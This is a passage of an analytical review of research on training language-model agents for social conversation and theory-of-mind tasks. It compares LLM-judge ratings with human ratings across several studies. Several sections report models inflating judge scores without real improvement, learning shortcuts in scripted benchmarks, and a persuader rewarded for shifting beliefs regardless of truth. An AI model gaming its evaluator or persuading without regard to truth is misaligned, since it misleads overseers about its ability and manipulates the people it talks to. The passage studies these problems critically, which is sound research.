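The two middle columns are correlations, where 1 means that GPT-4's scores rise and fall exactly with the raters' average and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last column is a kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Zhou and colleagues divided each scale into five equal bands, so two people guessing at random would choose the same band a fifth of the time. If $P$ is the share of cases in which two raters actually chose the same band, then

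$$\kappa=\frac{P-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

For goal completion, a kappa of 0.38 means that $P$ is about 0.51. Two people who had read the same conversation and knew both agents' private goals placed an agent in the same fifth of the scale only about half the time.

Raters agreed almost perfectly about secrets because hardly any agent revealed one, so nearly all the scores were zero. This left little variation for GPT-4's scores to match. When raters deducted points for a leaked secret or a broken rule, GPT-4 often deducted fewer, which makes it a poor judge of the behaviour that a safety test would look for.

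GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human raters of goal completion at this stage. On the difficult tasks, it rated people 1.10 points above the GPT-4 agent they were talking to, and human raters put the difference at 1.28. GPT-4 therefore didn't noticeably favour its own side of the conversation. Llama 2 would have been a worse judge, since its goal ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the human ones.

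### When a model trains on the judge's scores

Nobody had yet trained a model to please GPT-4 when Zhou and colleagues made this comparison. The Sotopia-π team did so, then had both GPT-4 and people rate the results. These are the goal scores for 28 conversations per model on the hard scenarios, all with GPT-3.5 as the partner:

| Agent | Rated by GPT-4 | Rated by people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
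| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The best small model scored 0.18 points below the model it had imitated when GPT-4 rated them, but 0.96 below when people did. Training improved it by 2.46 points according to GPT-4 and 1.40 according to people. GPT-4's ratings of the conversations also matched people's less closely after training, with a correlation of 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 for the best trained one.

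Some loss of this kind is to be expected whenever training selects for an imperfect score. Suppose the judge's score for a conversation is

$$J = H + e$$

where $H$ is the human rating and $e$ is an error unrelated to it. A conversation can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the best-scoring conversations tend to have some of both. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $J$ and $H$, conversations that the judge rates one point above average are on average only $\rho^2$ points above average for people. With the correlation of 0.71 that Zhou and colleagues found, this is half a point.

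People confirmed 57% of the gain in Sotopia-π, close to that figure, though the match may be a coincidence. A model that imitates the selected conversations can learn the judge's systematic errors, such as overrating polite restatements of the partner's point, but not its random ones, which follow no pattern. Reinforcement learning can inflate scores more than selection does, because the model may find ways to earn undeserved points that were rare or absent in the original conversations.

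However, the gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings opened mainly during behaviour cloning, which raised GPT-4's rating of the model by 1.57 points and the human rating by 0.66. The model then trained on its own best-rated conversations (self-reinforcement), which raised the ratings by 0.89 and 0.74, so people saw most of that gain too. The gap may have opened because a small model picks up GPT-4's manner more easily than its judgement about what to offer and when, and GPT-4 overrates the manner.

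The numbers are also less certain than they look. The team's significance tests imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference between two models' human ratings, so a difference had to be around 1.5 points to count as significant. None of the best model's differences in goal score reached that level, including its 1.40-point lead over the untrained model. But its gains in believability, relationship and social rules were significant.

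Large gaps can also occur without training on the judge's scores. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's average score for achieving its goals was 6.45 when GPT-4 did the scoring and 5.19 when people did, although the two averages cover somewhat different conversations.

Sotopia-π also filtered its human ratings. When two raters disagreed strongly, for instance by more than five points on the goal score, it discarded their ratings and collected new ones. This happened with about a fifth of the conversations, so the raters' final agreement on goals, a kappa of 0.60, is higher than it would have been with every rating included.

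People also rated how well the partner, GPT-3.5, met its own goal. When GPT-3.5 talked to GPT-4, GPT-4 scored 5.25 and GPT-3.5 scored 3.64. When it talked to the best trained model, the trained model scored 4.29 and GPT-3.5 scored 5.55. The trained model was better than GPT-4 at reaching outcomes that satisfied both sides, with a combined score of 9.84 compared with 8.89, but its partner scored higher than it did. Sotopia-π takes this as a sign that the two sides were more likely to agree. The scores would also fit a model that gives in too easily, a weakness that Ma and colleagues later noticed in their own cloned model.

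### Five judges and five partners

Yu and colleagues asked people to rate three versions of their model, with a behaviour-cloned model as the partner. The combined reward averages the credit for the goal, the relationship and knowledge.

| Training | Rated by GPT-4o | Rated by people | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
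| Combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.87 |

Human raters fully confirmed the first improvement but barely saw the second. Moving from Sotopia-π's method to the goal-only reward added 0.37 points according to GPT-4o and 0.39 according to people. Moving from there to the combined reward, which Yu and colleagues present as one of their two main contributions, added another 0.60 according to GPT-4o but only 0.09 according to people.

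The correlation rose at the same time, which is consistent with the widening gap because a correlation measures only whether the judge and the raters agree on which of a model's conversations went better. A judge that scored every conversation two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them and still overrate the model. If it added more points for one model than for another, it could also rank the two models wrongly.

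If GPT-4o does overrate pleasant conversations, the combined reward may widen the gap because it includes the relationship. A human rater who knows that the seller needed $90 and accepted $80 may be less impressed by a pleasant conversation.

The combined reward also lowered the score for keeping secrets, which isn't part of the goal score. The average over all scenarios was −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the goal-only reward. The combined reward may have encouraged agents to confide in their partners, since confiding can build a relationship. If GPT-4o is as lenient about secrets as GPT-4 was, people would have deducted more.

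Yu and colleagues deny that their model exploits the judge. They argue that reward hacking would show up as a gain that depends on one judge or one partner, or that disappears with people. They therefore rescored the conversations on the hard scenarios with five judges:

| Judge | Cloning only | Goal-only reward | Combined reward | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
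| GPT-4 | 6.76 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.06 | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.83 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.19 | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| People | – | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

The agreement among the five model judges makes it unlikely that the large gain in their scores is a quirk of GPT-4o. It doesn't explain the difference from the human ratings, because every model's scores showed a gain at least six times as large as people's scores did. Companies train these models on much of the same text and then tune them to give polite, thorough answers, so the models may well overrate the same things. Adding judges reduces only the errors that differ between judges, so it wouldn't correct an error they all share.

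Noise in the human ratings could be a better defence. Raters often disagree, and if their scores varied as much as in Sotopia-π, a true gain of 0.60 could have shown up as 0.09 by chance unless the sample was much larger. The human result would then be inconclusive, and people would still not have confirmed the improvement. Noise explains the level of the scores less well, since people rated all three versions between 1.4 and 1.9 points lower than GPT-4o did, and random disagreement wouldn't push every average in the same direction.

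The test with different partners, which GPT-4o judged, had less uniform results.

| Partner | Cloning only | Goal-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-cloned model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

Yu and colleagues report that the combined reward beat cloning with every partner, but the gain ranged from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude. A gain of 0.17 is hard to distinguish from chance, because the combined reward's score with GPT-4o as partner and judge differs by 0.22 between this comparison (7.39) and their main results (7.17). With Claude, the average over all seven dimensions fell slightly, from 3.35 with cloning to 3.24 with the combined reward. Models trained on the goal alone did worse than the cloned model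 with two of the five partners.

GPT-4o generated both the conversations that the model first imitated and the reward labels, and training helped most when GPT-4o was the partner. This suggests that the model learned, in part, how to deal with GPT-4o. People differ from GPT-4o at least as much as Claude does, so the small gain with Claude may better indicate how much training would help with people.

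The human check doesn't settle this. Yu and colleagues count a gain as reward hacking if it doesn't carry over to interactions with humans, but the people in this check only read transcripts and didn't interact with the model. The human raters in Sotopia-π didn't either.

### One model writing both parts

A simulated partner can also be unrealistic because it has information that a real person would not. The easiest way to simulate a conversation is to give one model both characters' goals and secrets and have it write the whole dialogue. *Is this the real life? Is this just fantasy?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with conversations between separate agents, each with only its own private information. The scripted characters achieved their goals more often. Fine-tuning a model on scripted conversations made it sound more natural but barely improved its success in cooperative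 scenes, where it had to work without the other side's information.

One of Sotopia's tasks, in which two strangers try to find a mutual friend, shows why. Suppose each has a list of ten friends, with only one name on both. A model writing both parts can see both lists, so it may have the first character simply ask, "Do you know Ana?", when Ana is the mutual friend. The dialogue sounds natural, and a judge would give it full marks.

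A model that imitates many such dialogues sees only its own list. If $x_1$ is what the first character knows, $x_2$ is what the second knows and $h$ is the conversation so far, the imitating model learns

$$\pi(a\mid h,x_1)=\sum_{x_2}P(x_2\mid h,x_1)\,P_{\text{script}}(a\mid h,x_1,x_2)$$

The trained model does what a scripted character would have done, averaged over everything its partner might know. In the example, it names one of its ten friends at random and is right one time in ten. A sensible person would ask where the other person works or went to school, since one answer could rule out half the list. The scripted characters never needed to ask, so the training data contain no such questions.

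Scripted haggling has the same flaw, since a buyer can open with an offer just above the lowest price the seller will take. This matters particularly for the view that conversation teaches social understanding, because scripting removes the need to find out what the partner knows or wants. A model trained on scripted dialogues learns to do without that understanding, even though the dialogues appear to show it.

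The main Sotopia training experiments avoid this problem by giving each agent its own prompt. In self-play, the two sides then share the model's weights but not their private information. The copies still have the same habits, which can make them better partners for each other than for people, as in Liao and colleagues' games.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

A simulated partner with its own private information may still not react as a person would. One difference is that GPT-4 is much wordier than people. An agent trained with GPT-4 as its partner is told in full what the other side thinks, so it gets little practice at inferring this from a curt reply.

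How listeners change their minds also matters. Cheng, Shen and colleagues studied this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (June 2026), using records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split each trial into pieces of evidence, which the prosecution presented over three rounds. A language model playing the court estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty and stated whether it would convict.

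They compared the models with several mathematical descriptions of how people revise beliefs. In one of these, Grether's model, the odds of guilt after hearing a piece of evidence are

$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A perfectly rational listener, who follows Bayes' rule, has $\alpha=\beta=1$. In this invented case, the court starts 20% sure of guilt (odds of 0.25) and hears testimony with a strength of 8.

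| Listener | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Belief in guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Underreacts to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Overreacts to evidence | 1 | 1.5 | 85% |
| Gives too little weight to the starting odds | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |

If the court convicts whenever it is more than 50% sure, this one witness is enough for every listener except the one who underreacts. A prosecutor who had practised only against the rational listener would stop too early with the listener who underreacts.

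Without special instructions, large models came fairly close to Bayes' rule. People often depart from it in different directions, so using one model as the partner in every episode represents a narrow range of listeners. Cheng and colleagues also cite Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that language models overestimate how rational people are. The models in the Old Bailey experiment did show one familiar human bias, convicting more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the verdict.

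The simulated court's verdicts also depended on the model. When told to follow Bayes' rule and shown the evidence most favourable to the defence first, GPT-5 convicted in 22% of cases after the first round and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The large models could follow the other equations reasonably well when a prompt described them, but the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, could not do so consistently. Cheng and You trained their persuader against this kind of listener.

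Reinforcement learning partly corrected this. Cheng and colleagues rewarded small models for stating the belief that a given equation predicted. On unfamiliar settings of the equations, the Llama model's average error fell from 24 to 17.5 percentage points. They then trained persuaders against a mixture of these listeners. Those persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12% more than persuaders trained only against rational listeners, including when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Training with varied partners evidently helps a persuader deal with a new model, though this experiment did not test the persuaders on people.

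Their closest comparison with real human decisions used 56,623 historical cases from 446 court sessions. For each session, they estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the verdicts and put those values in the model's prompt. With the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7 to 9.1% better than a written persona did. The comparison favored the equations because their values came from the court's own verdicts. Even so, the result casts some doubt on simulations that rely on personas, because a biography may make an agent sound like a particular person without making it weigh evidence as that person would.

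Simulated audiences sometimes predict people well. El and Zou's personas preferred the trained model's sales pitches about as often as human participants did. But choosing between two finished texts is much simpler than taking part in a conversation, where one unexpected reply can change the rest of the exchange. An agent trained with a simulated partner over thousands of episodes can also come to rely on the partner's unrealistic habits, even small ones.

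### A trial with human partners

A useful trial would let people talk to the trained models without telling them whether their partner was a person or a model. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to the untrained model, the cloned model, one of the versions trained with reinforcement learning, or another person. The scenes would be new, and participants would earn real money for meeting private goals. A buyer might receive a pound for every pound the agreed price fell below her limit, so that her result wouldn't depend on anybody's opinion of the transcript.

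The same agents would also play the scenes with simulated partners. Model judges would score every conversation, as would independent human raters who only read the transcripts. If the human raters saw no improvement even with simulated partners, the problem would be the model judge. If they saw improvement with simulated partners but not with human ones, the problem would be that the agent had adapted to its training partner.

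Participants should also give their own verdict. After the conversation, the researchers could show them the agent's private instructions and ask whether they would still accept the deal. A car buyer who learned that the seller had known about a failing gearbox would answer differently from one who had paid a fair price. Neither the agreed price nor the buyer's satisfaction at the time would reveal this difference.

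Such a trial has to be much larger than the existing human evaluations. If the ratings varied as much as they did in Sotopia-π, researchers would need roughly 430 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point. For a difference of 0.09, they would need more than 13,000. A trial with 430 conversations per model couldn't confirm an effect as small as the one people saw from the combined reward, but it would very probably detect a difference of 0.60, the size found in GPT-4o's ratings.

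## Whether trained agents model other minds or learn what scores well

Ratings of a conversation can't show whether a seller understood what worried the buyer or merely learned that reassurance closes sales. The higher empathy and compromise ratings that Jiang and colleagues reported after self-play have the same limitation. Researchers therefore also test whether models can infer what other people believe, using questions that psychologists developed for children.

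### False beliefs and nested beliefs

The story of Maxi and the chocolate is a false-belief task. Because Maxi's belief differs from the truth, a child who simply reports where the chocolate is gets the answer wrong. A harder version nests one belief inside another. Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, does this with stories that a computer script assembles. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reprint one in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*

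It opens with five people in a playroom and a tangerine in a blue crate. Olivia moves the tangerine to a blue pantry and leaves. Chloe leaves next, then Oliver. Lily moves the tangerine to a red bottle and leaves. Avery, now alone, puts it back in the crate and leaves too. If the story ended there, these would be some of the questions and answers:

| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the tangerine? | Blue crate |
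| 1 | Where does Lily think it is? | Red bottle |
| 2 | Where does Lily think Chloe thinks it is? | Blue pantry |
| 4 | Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is? | Blue pantry |

Lily saw Chloe leave while the tangerine was in the pantry, so the second-order answer is the pantry. The fourth-order answer is the same, because Chloe doesn't know of any later move and Oliver, who saw her leave, expects her to assume that everyone still believes the tangerine is there.

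### Stating a belief and using it

An agent also has to use what it knows about others. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 very short stories to test separately whether models can infer what a person knows and whether they can apply that to the person's behaviour. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the chips inside are mouldy. The model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould. It is then told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

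| Model | Knows what Mary believes | Predicts what she does | Judges what she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

The models tend to predict what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, so they score far below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models had the same weakness. GPT-5's score fell by at least 30 points between the first question and the second. Of the 21 models tested, only o1-preview got more than 80% of the predictions right.

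The high scores on the first question may overstate the models' ability. The main character in every SimpleToM story is unaware of the important fact, so a model that always answers "no, she doesn't know" would get full marks without considering what she could see.

Some of the failure comes from models correctly identifying a character's belief but not using it to predict behaviour unless prompted. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's belief 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with a brief update of the model's weights on a related, answered question raised it to 69.7%.

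An agent that can predict what others will do must still use that prediction to choose its own action. In the concert game described earlier, GPT-4 predicted that people would take turns but kept choosing its own favourite.

### High scores from very small models

Lu and colleagues tried to teach theory of mind to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. They trained the models on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM's script and from ExploreToM, a collection of stories selected to be hard for language models. The models earned 2 points for a correct answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and received a smaller reward for following the required format. The training included no fourth-order questions.

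A 7-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 84.5%, above GPT-4o's 69.0%. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, which people find very difficult. The larger model also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, a set of questions it hadn't trained on.

However, Lu and colleagues doubt that these tests require human-like reasoning. One reason is that the smaller models mostly stopped reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often repeated the answer or echoed the prompt. A model that answers a fourth-order question in a few words probably hasn't worked through four people's beliefs, at least not in writing.

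Another reason is that the models did equally well when they were trained only to reproduce correct answers, without examples of reasoning. After this training, the smallest model scored 88.2% on fourth-order questions, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.3% on Hi-ToM. Lu and colleagues suspect that the stories contain patterns that give away the answers. In ExploreToM, for example, "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of the questions and "no" to 4%, so the researchers left yes-or-no questions out of the training.

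The evidence for real reasoning is better for the 7-billion-parameter model, which kept writing out who had seen what. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% when Lu and colleagues gave it this reasoning. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence, although earlier sentences could also have revealed the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, treated the same way, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to only 55.8%.

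### When harder questions become easier

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested how far such gains transfer. They used three datasets, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. In FANToM, people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each of the seven possible combinations of these datasets, including each one alone, then tested every copy on twelve tasks.

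Models improved sharply on the datasets they had trained on. Training on FANToM, for instance, raised accuracy on it from 27.0% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, which none of the trained copies had seen, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when prompted to reason step by step. The test had about 600 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Training may have produced a small real gain on OpenToM, but it was far smaller than the gains on the familiar datasets.

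The skill didn't even transfer to another question format. One FANToM task uses the same kind of conversation but asks the model to list everyone who knows a certain fact or could answer a certain question. The model trained on FANToM scored 40.9% on these lists, slightly below the untrained model's 43.0%. Tracking what each person knew would have been enough to answer in either format.

The improvement on ToMi that Lu and colleagues found doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Like Hi-ToM's stories, ToMi's come from a script and involve objects moving between containers, so patterns learned from Hi-ToM may still work there. A language model wrote OpenToM's stories, and many of its questions require a further inference from what a character believes.

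The most revealing result comes from Hi-ToM itself. The table shows accuracy by order of belief:

| Training | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

A model that works through the beliefs one at a time is more likely to make a mistake on a longer chain. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it should answer 90% of first-order questions correctly but only about 66% of fourth-order ones, since $0.9^4\approx0.66$. The untrained model roughly follows this decline, while both trained models score higher as the questions get harder. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained models had found regularities in the script's stories that help more with higher-order questions.

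They don't identify the regularity, but the tangerine story suggests one. Suppose a model ignores the names in the question and always answers with the place where the tangerine was when the first person, Olivia, left. This is correct whenever the question mentions Olivia, because she knows of no later move and everyone saw her go. If a question names $n$ of the five people at random, the probability that Olivia is among them is

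$$P=\frac{n}{5}$$

The rule would therefore be right at least 20% of the time on first-order questions and at least 80% on fourth-order ones. It also gives the right answer to the fourth-order question in the example, even though that question leaves Olivia out, because nobody had moved the tangerine by the time Chloe left.

The model trained only on fourth-order questions has a similar pattern, with scores rising from 35.0% to 85.8%. Its first-order score was also far below the 65.8% it had before training. Training may have replaced belief tracking with a shortcut that works mainly when many people are named. The full stories have several such rounds, so the models' actual shortcut may be different or more complicated.

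All these models trained on questions about a finished story, whereas an agent in Sotopia takes part in the story and can ask its partner what she knows. It can't exploit the tendency of scripted stories to put the answer early. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about interactive training. They show that models trained with reinforcement learning will learn a shortcut where one exists, and conversation also has shortcuts, such as using a warm tone to get a higher score from the judge. Transfer has also been uneven in conversational settings, as in He and colleagues' hidden-role games and the Concordia contest.

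### Questions designed to resist shortcuts

*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging, and attributes much of the problem to the training questions. Experts wrote 800 questions for the study, designed so that matching words or patterns would lead to a wrong answer. A story from ToMBench, an existing public test, shows the kind of mistake the study aimed to prevent. A robot that lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human spins around like a graceful dancer. Asked what the robot might be imitating, a model that relies on matching words picks the dancer, but the only option the robot could have seen is a glowing mushroom. People got almost 90% of the new questions right. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed below 61%, although both scored nearly 90% on Lu and colleagues' questions.

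Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 700 of these questions and rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer. Their reward has roughly this form:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,\bigl(w_1R_{\text{answer}}+w_2R_{\text{order}}+w_3R_{\text{content}}\bigr)\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The weights $w$ change during training so that the reasoning gradually counts for more. For $R_{\text{order}}$, GPT-4o judges whether the model first covers what happened, then what people think and want, and then gives an answer. A separate reward model provides $R_{\text{content}}$, which measures whether each step fits the story. Because $R_{\text{length}}$ multiplies everything else, a correct answer receives little reward if the reasoning is repetitive or far too long.

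These are the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on some of the tests:

| Test | Untrained | Trained on answers only | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 61.8% | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0% | 62.3% | 70.8% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| SocialIQA (everyday situations) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| Average of all eight tests | 58.8% | 70.0% | 72.7% |

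The model hadn't trained on any of the five named tests, so training on a few hundred good questions can transfer, though Sarangi and Salam's results might suggest otherwise. About four fifths of the average gain came from rewarding answers alone, so the choice of questions mattered more than supervising the reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the two contributed about equally.

The largest gain, on SimpleToM, is the easiest to explain without assuming that the model learned to reason about other minds. Many of the training questions involve somebody who has missed something, and the main character in SimpleToM is always ignorant, so a model that learned to assume ignorance would do very well. This explains the gains on Hi-ToM and EmoBench less well. But all eight tests are multiple choice, so they can't show whether the model would deal with people any better.

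### From questions to conversation

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took several methods that raise scores on theory-of-mind tests and tried them in conversation. For one of these, they rewrote the training stories in the first person and trained Llama-3.1-8B with the reinforcement learning method of Lu and colleagues. This did not significantly improve how well the model solved problems, edited documents or wrote code with simulated users.

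In emotional support conversations, the trained model's listening ratings rose slightly on both datasets, but its ethics ratings fell from 5.85 to 5.50 on one and from 5.92 to 5.52 on the other. Prompting an unchanged model to take the user's perspective worked better overall. When 100 people talked to the models and ranked their replies, they ranked the reinforcement-trained version first 11.3% of the time and the untrained one 19.2% of the time, though the overall differences between versions were not statistically significant.

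This experiment tests whether training on questions helps in conversation. A study of Sotopia-style training would instead have to test the agent's theory of mind before and after it practised with partners.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) comes closer to that, because its persuader trains in conversation and has to use its partner's beliefs. Before each turn, the persuader, a model with 3 billion parameters, lists three objections its partner might have. A separate classifier reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the partner agrees with each one. The objections and estimates go into the persuader's prompt, so it can concentrate on the objections its partner holds.

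The reward depends on how much of the possible change in opinion a turn achieves. The partner rates its agreement with the claim, $s$, and with the opposite claim, $s'$, from 0 to 4, and the software combines the two:

$$S=0.5+\frac{s-s'}{8}$$

If the partner rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 before the persuader's turn, $S$ is 0.25. If it rates both 2 afterward, $S$ rises to 0.5. The persuader has gained 0.25 of a possible 0.75, so its reward is one third.

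Without PPO training, information about its partner's beliefs did not help the small model, whose average effect on the partner was 8.4 percentage points without the information and 8.2 with it. After training, the effect was 19.2 points with the information and 14.5 when Han and colleagues removed it from the prompt. The model had learned to act on what it was told about its partner's beliefs, which many models in SimpleToM fail to do.

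The persuader hadn't necessarily learned to infer its partner's beliefs, since the classifier did that. The classifier was also essential. When Han and colleagues trained a persuader with the list of objections but no estimate of the partner's attitudes, its effect was only 11.9 points, compared with 14.7 for a persuader trained with no such information.

The benefit also depended on the partner. The table shows the average shift in percentage points for two persuaders. Only the Qwen partner took part in the training.

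| Persuader | Training | Qwen partner | Llama partner | Phi-4 partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | With partner information | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama | None | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning only | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama | With partner information | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

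The information helped the Llama persuader with every partner, though less with the unfamiliar ones. With the information, the Qwen persuader did worse against the Llama partner, and against Phi-4 it performed about as well as it had before any training. The experiment didn't test persuasion on people. Human experts only read 100 of the conversations and judged the partner's final opinion, and their judgments matched the partner's own report 78% of the time.

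ToMAP also makes it harder to separate social understanding from persuasive skill. The persuader did better when it took its partner's beliefs into account, but training rewarded it for changing those beliefs whether or not the claim was true.

### Whether the models are simply too small

People who expect interactive training to produce social understanding can argue that small models may lack the capacity to track several people's beliefs. If so, their failures are weak evidence about larger models. Lu and colleagues' results partly support this argument, since only their largest models kept reasoning at length. Sarangi and Salam limit their conclusion to small models, and they tested only one size.

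But model size can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 also predicted behaviour much less reliably than it identified beliefs. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, a model with 20 billion parameters did worse on SimpleToM than one with 7 billion. A reminder more than doubled Llama's accuracy without adding any parameters, so the model already had part of the ability. Saxena and colleagues caution that the remaining failures don't prove a lack of capacity, because a better method might have removed them.

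A test could use pairs of conversations that differ only in what the partner knows. For example, a car buyer has read the inspection report in one conversation but not in the other. The seller's instructions include whether she has read it, and everything said so far is identical. A seller that takes her knowledge into account will explain the report only if she hasn't read it. The model playing the seller should get credit only if it responds appropriately in both conversations. A model that always explains the report would then score zero, though it would be right in half of the conversations, and one that chose randomly between explaining and not explaining would score 25%.

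Researchers could give this test to several sizes of one model before and after self-play, using new scenes and new partners. Some copies should train only by imitation, because imitation alone matched reinforcement learning in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Others should play the same scenes under a reward that doesn't depend on what the partner knows, to show how much practice alone contributes. Each copy should take the test with and without a reminder of what the partner knows.

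If capacity is the limit, small models should fail even with the reminder, while larger ones should improve after the same training. If the models have the ability but don't use it, the reminder should help before training, and they should no longer need it after successful training. If the models learn shortcuts, scores should rise on the training scenes but not on the new pairs, whatever the model's size. Adding matched pairs to the training should then help without making the models larger, because no single response would earn the reward in both conversations of a pair.
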